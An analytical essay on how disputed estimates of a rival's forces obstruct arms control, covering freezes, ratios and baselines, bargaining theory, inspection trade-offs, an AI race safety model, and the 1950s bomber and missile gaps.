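# Disputed assessments of who is ahead as an obstacle to arms limitation agreements

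## Freezes, ratios and the need for an agreed starting point

Arms control is any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. This definition, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961, is still the usual one. Arms control includes bans on whole classes of weapon, limits on numbers of weapons, and demilitarised zones. *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's study of when rivals sign such agreements, finds about 225 of them since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

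Before two states can agree to freeze their forces or keep them in some proportion, they need some idea of how large those forces are, and they often disagree. Outright bans mostly avoid this difficulty. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies several times credited the Soviet Union with far more weapons than it had or went on to build. Today's estimates of how far China trails the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) also conflict. Even where estimates were badly wrong, however, disputes over them may not have hindered agreement.

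### Five terms and one example

Suppose A and B are rivals, and nobody disputes that A has 100 missiles. B says it has 60, but A's intelligence services believe B has 90.

B's figure of 60 is declared data, meaning data a state provides about its own forces. A's figure of 90 is an estimate, one side's judgement of the other's present strength based on incomplete evidence. Either could be wrong, since B may be hiding 30 missiles or A's analysts may have counted empty silos.

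Now suppose the same analysts expect B to have 150 missiles in five years. That is a projection, a judgement of what the other side will have at a future date. It also depends on guesses about B's factories, budgets and plans, so it can be wrong even when the estimate it starts from is right. American agencies have routinely put both kinds of judgement into one document, the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which sets out their agreed view and notes any dissents. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, describes NIEs on Soviet forces that typically looked five years ahead.

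The balance is the relative strength of the two sides on a stated measure at a stated date. B puts it at 100 to 60 in A's favour, and A puts it at 100 to 90. The measure matters as much as the count. If each of B's missiles carries three warheads and each of A's carries one, B leads by 180 warheads to 100 even on its own lower figure. A similar issue arose in February 2026, when New START expired. This 2010 US–Russian treaty had set equal limits on the two sides' long-range nuclear weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the American official Thomas DiNanno objected that the treaty had left out shorter-range "tactical" weapons, of which Russia has more, and called the difference an "intolerable disadvantage". Two states can therefore accept every count and still argue about who is ahead. They also have a motive to do so, because states usually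 prefer to limit the arms in which others lead, according to *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon of the field (Tulliu and Schmalberger 2003).

The last term, the baseline, means the starting figures from which the parties calculate a freeze, a ratio or a reduction. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a companion handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines baseline information as information that is correct at a particular time and that serves for verifying later changes. The hard part is agreeing on which figures are correct. In the example, the baseline for B could be 60, 90, or a figure in between that the two sides settle on. UNIDIR notes that under some treaties each party accepts what the others declare, while other treaties allow the parties to negotiate the figures or to send inspectors at once to confirm them.

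It would be a mistake to assume that the declaration is always the lie. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would cut his armed forces by a third, from what he said were 3,624,000 men. The current NIE had them at 4,325,000, about 19 per cent more. Some CIA analysts suspected that Khrushchev might be right, and Allen Dulles, who headed the agency, called for a fresh look. The American army, navy and air force each supplied a figure for their Soviet counterparts, and the total came out higher still. CIA analysts then pressed the services to justify their numbers in detail, which in many cases they could not do. By May, Garthoff recounts, the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". (No treaty depended on it, which probably made the climb-down easier.)

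### What changes with the number believed

Three common kinds of agreement give the following results for A and B.

| Agreement | If B has 60 | If B has 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | A stays at 100, B at 60 | A stays at 100, B at 90 |
| Ratio of 5:3, with A at 100 | B keeps everything | B destroys 30 |
| Equal ceiling of 80 | A destroys 20, B may build 20 | A destroys 20, B destroys 10 |

A freeze is an agreement that both sides stop where they are. It can be drafted without any numbers, as a promise that neither side will build another missile. But the balance it makes permanent depends on whose count is right. A keeps a lead of 40 if B has 60 missiles, as B says, but a lead of only 10 if B has 90, as A estimates, and a government that would sign for the first might refuse the second. Without an agreed starting number, the freeze is also hard to verify. Suppose that two years later A's inspectors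 find 75 missiles in B. If B started with 60, it has cheated by 15, but if it started with 90, it has scrapped 15 that it was entitled to keep. A cannot tell which happened unless it watched every factory in the meantime.

A ratio formula fixes one side's permitted total as a proportion of the other's. At 5:3, if A has 100 missiles, B may have 60. B says it has 60, so by its account both sides comply on the day they sign. A believes B has 90 and must first destroy 30. If B is telling the truth, those 30 do not exist, and B could satisfy A only by destroying half of its real force. The negotiators could instead leave B's force as it is and allow A five missiles for every three of B's, but A's limit would then be 100 if B has 60 and 150 if B has 90. The ratio itself is also open to dispute, because one meant to reflect the existing balance as A sees it would be 10:9.

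An equal ceiling, which sets the same absolute limit for both sides whatever each has now, is much less sensitive to such disputes. Under a limit of 80 each, A has to destroy 20 whoever is right about B. New START worked this way. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, gives its limits for each side as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 800 launchers (deployed or not), and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The parties to such an agreement need a count only to check compliance afterwards. But this can merely postpone the dispute. If B announces that it has 60 missiles and nothing to destroy, A will conclude that B is already ten over the limit.

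A's higher estimate makes the ceiling look better to A. If B has 60, A disarms while B is free to build up, whereas if B has 90, both sides cut. The same estimate makes the freeze look worse, because it shrinks the lead that A would keep. Whether an exaggerated view of the other side counts against a deal therefore depends on the terms.

Percentage cuts depend most on the baseline. UNIDIR gives the example of a treaty with a baseline of 35,000 troops and a reduction of 10 per cent a year for five years, which makes the first year's target 31,500. A state that declared 35,000 troops but really had 30,000 would meet that target without cutting any. A state can therefore gain by overstating its forces under percentage cuts, whereas under the 5:3 ratio B gains by understating them, because if it has 90 missiles and gets A to accept a figure of 60, it keeps all 90.

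A complete ban avoids most of this. Any missile found afterwards is a violation, whatever the baseline was, and UNIDIR reports that this advantage encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to choose zero for intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Even so, A would want to know whether the 60 missiles B destroyed were all it had or only 60 out of 90.

### How states learn about each other's forces

States learn about each other's forces partly by spying and partly from what the other side tells them. Satellites photograph bases, radars track missile tests, and listening stations intercept signals. Diplomats call these methods "national technical means", a phrase that SIPRI's *Verification* traces to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and that also serves as a euphemism for other intelligence work. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011)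 points out that the United States and Russia would use these methods with or without a treaty, but inspectors enter the other country only under one. Treaties add declarations, which each side can compare with its own intelligence, and inspections, which confirm the declarations on site. Somebody must then decide whether the evidence amounts to compliance. The Congressional Research Service calls this step essentially political, because some uncertainty almost always remains. Inspection good enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where a state is weak and expose it to attack or loss, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

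The United States and Russia have recently lost some of these sources of information. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two countries made eighteen inspection visits a year under New START. The visits stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told Dumbacher in *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that he expects American estimates to widen into "a range of possibilities" and commanders to ask for more weapons as a precaution. Meanwhile, proposals for a freeze have returned. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball responded in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) by calling on those three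 countries, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. For Washington and Moscow, the baseline would rest on figures that no inspector has checked for years, and China never took part in the New START inspections.

### The claim in four premises

To say that disputed assessments prevented an agreement is to say four things:

1. The estimates were wrong, or the two sides disputed them.
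2. The people making the decision believed the estimates, or had to answer to people who did.
3. That belief made the terms on offer unacceptable.
4. Without it, a deal was within reach.

A case supports the claim only if all four hold, so each case needs judging premise by premise.

An error in an estimate is usually the easiest part of the problem to establish, because historians can compare the estimate with the real number once the archives open. But a dispute is enough to prevent agreement on a baseline, even when one side is right. If B has 90 missiles, as A estimates, but declares a different number, they still have no shared number to start from.

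A president may privately doubt an estimate and still need the votes of senators who accept it. The US Senate must approve a treaty by two thirds of the senators voting. It approved New START by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty would have failed if seven of its supporters had voted against it.

An inflated estimate of a rival's forces can block an agreement only if someone has proposed terms, such as a freeze or a ratio. Without a proposal, the estimate may still feed an arms build-up. Even when there is an offer, a government may refuse it for reasons unrelated to the count. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states often negotiate to gain an advantage over a rival. A government with that aim could know exactly what forces the other side has and still reject an even-handed deal. Other governments refuse because they will not let inspectors in. In either case, the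 government can conveniently blame a disputed count for its refusal.

Whether a deal was within reach is the hardest question, since it concerns something that did not happen. By Vaynman's count, agreements are rare even where both sides stand to gain, so a negotiation can fail without a mistaken estimate. Vaynman even argues that doubt about a rival can help, and that the Soviet and American governments probably signed their 1987 missile treaty because of their doubts about each other. Those doubts were about intentions, not the number of missiles, so the argument does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that uncertainty always works against agreement. Good evidence for a lost deal would be a negotiator's own record that a different figure would have produced one, or a similar agreement soon after somebody corrected the estimate.

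The episodes to judge in this way are, by date:

- 1921–22: the Washington naval conference and its ratio for battleships
- 1955–58: the "bomber gap", about Soviet long-range bombers
- 1957–61: the "missile gap", about Soviet intercontinental missiles
- 1972: the count of missile submarines in SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreements to limit strategic arms
- 1973–89: the Vienna talks on troops in central Europe
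- Mid-1970s to early 1980s: the "window of vulnerability", about the safety of American land-based missiles
- 1990: the treaty on conventional forces in Europe
- 2026: the gap between the United States and China in AI

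## How disagreement about the balance can prevent a deal

To explain how a belief about the balance could make the terms on offer unacceptable, political scientists usually borrow a mechanism from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, since they could agree beforehand on whatever the war would settle and avoid the losses of fighting. The same puzzle applies to arms races. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), although rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome their arming would produce and save the money.

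### When a mutually acceptable split exists

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80.

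For an arms race, let the prize be 1, meaning everything the two sides compete over, and let racing cost each side 0.1. A side that expects to finish the race with a share of 0.70 will accept any settlement worth at least 0.60. If its rival expects 0.40, the rival will accept 0.30. These minimum demands add up to 0.90, so any split that gives the first side between 0.60 and 0.70 suits both. If the two sides expect 0.75 and 0.50, however, their minimum demands are 0.65 and 0.40, which add up to 1.05, more than there is to divide. With expected shares *a* and *b*, a split exists only if

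(*a* − 0.1) + (*b* − 0.1) ≤ 1, which is the same as *a* + *b* ≤ 1.2.

Some disagreement is therefore harmless. Expectations of 0.70 and 0.40 cannot both be right, but racing is costly enough that both governments could still gain from a deal. If racing cost each of them 0.2, the limit would rise to 1.4, leaving room for more disagreement. Ignorance alone does not prevent a deal either. Two governments with no idea who would win might both put their chances at 0.50, and they could settle easily. Fearon adds that leaders who dislike gambling will accept a still wider range of settlements.

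Fearon considers three reasons why two sensible governments might disagree by enough to exceed the limit. Leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric, analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated, or each side may have private information, such as knowledge of its own strength or intentions that the other lacks. Fearon accepts only private information as a fully rational explanation, because perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. That is a severe standard. The CIA and the American armed services disagreed about Soviet manpower in 1960 even though they worked for one government and presumably shared most of their evidence.

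Private information alone does not prevent a bargain either, since the two sides could share what they know, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to misrepresent it. If A adjusts its demands to whatever B says about its own strength, B will say whatever gets it the best terms, whether it is strong or weak. Knowing this, A will ignore what B says. B's claim becomes believable only if B backs it with an action that a weaker state would be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and building weapons, but building weapons works against the aim of limiting them.

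### Why a side that thinks it is behind may refuse to stop

In this model, a side that expects to do badly is easy to satisfy. If the two sides expect 0.40 and 0.45, their minimum demands add up to 0.65, leaving plenty to share. Yet in the bomber gap, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability, Americans feared that they were behind or soon would be. By Fearon's logic, that fear should have made the United States more willing to settle.

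The difference is in what a freeze offers. Fearon's two states can choose any split they like, whereas a freeze offers them one, the present balance. A government will compare that with what it expects to have after a race, and accept the freeze only if

present share ≥ expected future share − cost of racing,

where both shares are the ones it believes in. Take a government that thinks it has 0.45 now and would reach 0.60 by racing, at a cost of 0.1. Racing is worth 0.50 to it, so it refuses to stop at 0.45. If its true share was 0.70 all along, and it had known this, it would have accepted, as long as it still expected 0.60 from a race.

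That last condition matters, as the other rows of this table show.

| Share it believes it has now | Share it expects after a race | Value of racing | Response to a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Refuses |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Accepts |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Refuses |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Accepts |

A government that underrates its present position by 0.25 may underrate its prospects by the same amount. If it corrects both errors, it moves from the first row to the third but still refuses a freeze, because it still expects to gain 0.15 from a race that costs 0.1. A historian who wants to show that a wrong estimate blocked a freeze therefore also needs to know what officials expected to gain from racing.

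In the last row, the government thinks it is behind and expects to fall further behind, which is an excellent reason to freeze at once. So a gloomy estimate of the present and a gloomy projection of the future have opposite effects. (A projection of what the rival will build settles only part of the question, since the government must also guess how much it could build in reply.)

A freeze also needs the rival's agreement. If the first side really has 0.70, a freeze holds the rival at 0.30, and the rival will refuse if it expects to finish a race with more than 0.40. Correcting the estimate may therefore persuade only one of the two governments. In 1964 the United States, no longer believing that it was behind, proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at current levels. The Soviet government rejected the proposed inspections, but Coe and Vaynman note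 in their appendix that it also objected that the freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

Two sides whose estimates of the balance lead them to refuse a freeze may still both accept an equal ceiling. Suppose each believes that it has 0.40 now and would reach 0.55 by racing. Each values the race at 0.45, so neither will accept a freeze at 0.40. But an equal ceiling would give each of them 0.50, which both prefer to racing.

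### Reasons to hide strength or weakness

Two rivals can both think they are behind because each keeps its programme secret and has to guess at the other's. A state may keep quiet because a public success could spur its rival to hurry, but the rival may then imagine the worst. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the example of the American atomic bomb project, in which one side feared a competitor whose progress it could not see. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

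The opposite mistake is for both sides to expect to win. Each knows its own troops, plans and factories better than its rival's. Each also has a reason to sound confident, in the hope of better terms, and to keep its plans secret, because they work better against an opponent who has not seen them. If their expectations add up to more than 1.2, no ratio or ceiling whose value they agree on will satisfy both. A freeze might, if they also disagree about the current balance. Suppose the sides that expect 0.75 and 0.50 believe that they already have 0.70 and 0.45. Racing is worth 0.65 to one and 0.40 to the other, so each prefers to keep the balance it believes it has. They could agree to a freeze as long as neither insisted on a count of existing forces.

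In other cases the weaker side knows that it is weak and hides it, because a rival that found out might attack or demand more in negotiations, and allies might lose faith. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned ministers that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain could tolerate this only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called it the "bareness of the cupboard". According to Coe and Vaynman, British ministers also worried that France would see how little Britain's promise to help it against a German attack was worth. Some governments go further and claim strength they do not have, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about Soviet missile production. Such a bluff can frighten the rival into concessions, but the rival may instead decide to catch up before it agrees to any limit. The weaker side then loses the chance of a freeze,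 and it cannot easily repair the damage, because an honest count would expose the bluff.

A state that is stronger than its rival believes may also want to hide its strength, so that the rival does not prepare. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Those estimates add up to nearly 1.5, so a settlement both sides preferred could have existed only if their combined losses from the war were going to equal about half the value of the prize. The Japanese knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army, and they had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than the Russians had on theirs. Most historians think that Japan would have compromised over Korea and Manchuria if Russia had been willing.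 But Russian leaders had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing demonstration would have put them on guard.

Russia demanded too much in a negotiation over territory because its rival's strength was hidden. In negotiations over an arms freeze, hidden strength may have the opposite effect. A government that underestimates its rival overestimates its own share of current arms, so it is more willing to freeze them at present levels, at least until someone counts the weapons.

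### Why states do not simply show their numbers

Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspections, which should address both bluff and secrecy, because of the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state is tempted to arm while the other watches. The first can stay closed, leaving the second to rely on spies and satellites, or it can accept monitoring. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

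Suppose that deterring a violation requires a 60 per cent chance of detecting it. If the inspected state can safely allow monitoring that gives an 80 per cent chance, any level from 60 to 80 per cent will support an agreement. If it can safely allow only 40 per cent, no level of inspection will work. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is therefore the other information that inspectors pick up.

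The model concerns new arming, but the same problem arises when two sides count existing forces to set a baseline. In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union took a census of each other's forces. Its analysts expected the United States to benefit more from the incidental information, because Soviet society was closed, but they thought detailed inspection of atomic research would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily". They recommended keeping some technical data out of the census, even though only unrestricted inspection could ensure that the Soviet Union disclosed everything.

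Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three groups of negotiations. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. Those limits would have required inspectors, because conscripts could return to the ranks quickly and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain did not want inspectors to see what forces it had.

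During the Cold War, American officials doubted their own 1964 proposal for inspecting a freeze. They feared that visits to production plants would expose secrets about American warheads, but without the visits they could not check Soviet compliance. By 1972, when the two sides signed SALT I, satellites could count launchers, so the negotiators dropped inspections and limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves. Satellites were not enough to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the Soviet Union built the banned SS-20 in the same factory as the permitted SS-25. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and place. Their colleagues in Washington then considered that the same right would let Soviet inspectors into even a breakfast cereal factory, and nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops". The solution was a sensor at the Soviet factory's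 exit that could tell the two missiles apart by their second stages without anyone opening the canisters.

In the most dramatic case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him, had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the 2003 war would not have happened. This is a strong claim, since Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But their explanation that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam fits the record well, particularly because most of the obstruction took place at his palaces and at sites belonging to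 the office that guarded him.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The documents do show that officials on several sides refused inspections because they worried about exposing secrets.

A refusal to admit inspectors is a competing explanation for many failed negotiations. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both states know the balance perfectly, and a deal can still fail. When talks collapse during a dispute over the numbers, the refusal to admit inspectors may have caused both the collapse and the dispute. In that case, a better estimate would have saved the talks only if it also reduced the need for inspectors, as satellites did.

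The trade-off also varies with the weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. States have managed to limit long-range missiles, which are easy to tell from civilian technology and have few uses. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but they are narrow enough for states to tolerate intensive inspection. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is used almost everywhere, inspectors need to see a great deal and will learn too much. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements in this "dead zone", which includes drones and cyber weapons.

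### Whether rival optimism can last

Some theorists doubt that rational governments could stay too optimistic for long. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that a side's willingness to fight is evidence of what it knows. When the side that expects 0.75 sees its rival, which expects 0.50, turn down a share of 0.35, it should ask what the rival knows. If it then lowers its expectation to 0.68, the total falls to 1.18 and there is again a split that both would accept. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot lead two sides to fight if both know war to be wasteful and war happens only when both prefer it to a settlement.

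Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that real crises do not meet those conditions. A government that is unsure of its rival's strength can make a modest demand that the rival will certainly accept, or a bigger one that the rival may reject. The more optimistic the government is, the more attractive it finds the bigger demand, and sometimes the rival rejects it. A strong state may also have to take dangerous steps to prove that it is not bluffing. In an earlier version, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, they accept Fey and Ramsay's mathematics but show that relaxing either of two assumptions makes war possible if there is enough optimism.

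The condition that both sides must choose conflict fits arms control poorly, because an agreement needs both sides' consent and one refusal is enough to keep a race going. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) find that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for war. If arms races work the same way, conflicting expectations may prevent a particular deal, but their presence alone doesn't show that they did.

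A different objection is that doubt about a rival's intentions can help bring about an agreement. Vaynman describes two ways this can happen. Governments that are, say, 90 per cent sure a rival would cheat sign nothing. If a change of leader or public unrest in the rival country lowers that to 60 per cent, they still expect cheating but are willing to risk an agreement with close inspections. Governments that were relying on an informal understanding respond to the same kind of upheaval by writing the understanding down, usually with light reporting requirements. Vaynman supports this with a dataset of agreements between adversaries and with case studies that include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

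Vaynman's account is consistent with the arithmetic of shares. Two states could be unsure of each other's good faith, which on that account would help them reach a deal, but their disagreement about who was ahead could still prevent one.

### What knowing a rival's capability does to a race

It is tempting to conclude that rivals would always be safer if they knew each other's true strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested this idea with a model of two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state starts with a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance *k* is *x* − *s*. The first state's chance of winning is

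e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a small lead counts. With *m* at 1, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 per cent chance of winning, and with *m* at 10 it gives 73 per cent. The winner then deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus their "enmity", a number that expresses how much a state minds losing to this rival.

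Emery-Xu and colleagues compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In their simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

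An accurate count showing that two rivals are almost level could make their race more dangerous. In the extreme case, where capabilities are public and the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, and therefore an even chance of disaster. A gap of only 0.09 lowers safety to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90 per cent.

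Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the Soviet Union might have averted the American missile build-up by credibly revealing its real capability. Their model supports this only loosely. States in the model may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range of possible values and how likely each is, so they can't make the kind of mistake the Americans made when they took a much weaker rival for a stronger one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave agreements out of the model and name them as a subject for further work. If states could negotiate, a narrow gap might help them agree to a freeze, because neither side would have to accept a clearly inferior position.

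## Forecasts taken for counts: the bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s American intelligence agencies twice projected a Soviet lead in weapons that could reach the United States, first in bombers and then in missiles. The agencies were estimating what Soviet factories could produce some years ahead, but politicians, journalists and many officers came to treat the figures as a count of what the Soviet Union had or was bound to have. Neither lead ever existed. If exaggerated assessments obstruct arms limitation, the effect should be visible here, because the errors were enormous and the two governments were discussing some form of limits for most of the period.

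### The bomber gap

The aircraft at issue was a four-engined Soviet jet bomber that American analysts called the Bison and compared with their own B-52. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how the numbers grew. At the Aviation Day display in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted ten Bisons, then a formation of nine, then another nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many as it could fly past on one day, so it estimated more than fifty from the 28 counted.

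The real number was probably ten. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, which introduces a set of declassified NIEs, the same aircraft seem to have circled round and passed the stand again in different formations. (Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.)

A much larger error came from projecting the fleet forward. Air Force analysts knew the floor area of the Bison factory from German reconnaissance photographs taken during the Second World War. They assumed that the factory worked two shifts, that output would rise along the "learning curve" familiar from American aircraft plants, and that a second factory would open later. These assumptions produced a forecast of about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had also suggested that an attacker would need about 500 bombers to hit the important targets in the United States. The analysts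 assumed that Soviet leaders wanted that ability, so the two calculations seemed to confirm each other. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of another heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear, in service.

The agencies had attached a warning to their figures, and anyone who repeated only the figures left it out. Their NIE of March 1956 described forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire" and probably would acquire by 1959, but added that the agencies could not say with confidence that it would have them.

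The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but its economists were allowed to study Soviet military spending, and they used that permission to look into bomber production. They noticed that the tail numbers in photographs of Bisons ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, and producing about half as many as the NIE said. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. The higher estimate also helped it defend its budget, since a large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one.

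Accounts conflict on whether the U-2, the high-altitude spy plane that first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956, fed this scare or ended it. In one common version, an early flight photographed 30 Bisons on a single airfield, and analysts multiplied by the number of Soviet bomber bases. The CIA (1992), in its once-secret history of the U-2, reports instead that photographs of nine long-range bomber bases from the July flights showed no Bisons at any of them. The White House turned down Air Force requests for extra B-52s because of those pictures. The CIA's version is the better one because its historians worked from the mission files and the photo-interpreters' own records.

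Yet *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports that American intelligence overstated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. Both histories can be right, because the CIA showed the photographs to very few people. The flights settled the question for Eisenhower and a small circle around him more than a year before the written estimates were corrected. The CIA barred the photographs from its own publications, and many analysts who worked on Soviet forces never saw them. When the agency gave out lower production figures in November 1956 without naming its source, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to save money.

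### The missile gap in successive estimates

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence then simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. A CIA review gives the analysts more credit, saying they knew that the Soviet Union had cut back its bomber programme and inferred that it was putting the effort into missiles. That inference was reasonable, and correct about the direction of Soviet policy, but it did not indicate how many missiles there would be.

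| NIE issued | Main figures for Soviet ICBMs | Dissents on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or of 1961 with a crash programme | – |
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959; 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | – |
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960; 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: about 140 in mid-1961. Air Force: 185 in mid-1961, 640 in mid-1963 |
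| August 1960 | 400 in mid-1963 (the CIA's choice) | Army and Navy: about 50 in mid-1961, 200 in mid-1963. Air Force: about 200 in mid-1961, 700 in mid-1963 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961; 150–300 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: "a few" in mid-1961. Air Force: at least 120 in mid-1961, 550 in mid-1963 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that date, with little growth in the next few months | Air Force: faster growth |

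The Soviet Union had four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. These figures come from a CIA study by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. The range that the agencies forecast in February 1960 for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times the actual number.

No agency's estimate was close at that point. Kaplan writes that the Army and Navy estimated about 50 for mid-1961 in the February document, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, but the text published by the State Department's Office of the Historian gives their figure as about 140. The lower figure comes from the NIE of August 1960, and Kaplan has probably confused the two documents. In February all the agencies, including the Air Force, agreed that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 launchers in mid-1961. They disagreed most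 about later years.

### How little the numbers rested on

American radars and listening posts could follow Soviet missile tests, so the agencies had a good idea of what the missile could do, but they had almost no evidence about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them.

By the summer of 1958 the CIA knew of only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the agency's director, Allen Dulles, that it must be missing some. In Lanphier's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country about to deploy 100 could not have fired only six. An interagency committee searched for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier's reasoning was sound, but the error was in the projected deployment rather than the count of tests. CIA officials reached that conclusion slowly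 over the following months, partly because they had no other projection.

In 1960, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, another NIE published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, conceded that an exhaustive search had found no operational launch site beyond the test range and had not established a production rate. The agencies still believed that mass production was under way, because three years had passed since the first test, most tests had succeeded, and the rate of firing had increased. They thought all this made Khrushchev's claims about production more credible. That spring a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force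 answered, correctly, that the U-2 had not yet photographed most of the Soviet Union. Before satellites, there was no way to prove that the missiles were not in the areas nobody had seen.

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the NIEs, admitted in a February 1961 briefing note that the evidence on production was so poor that the office would have preferred to give no numbers. It gave them because the missile was too important to leave out. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file of papers on the affair, includes this note.

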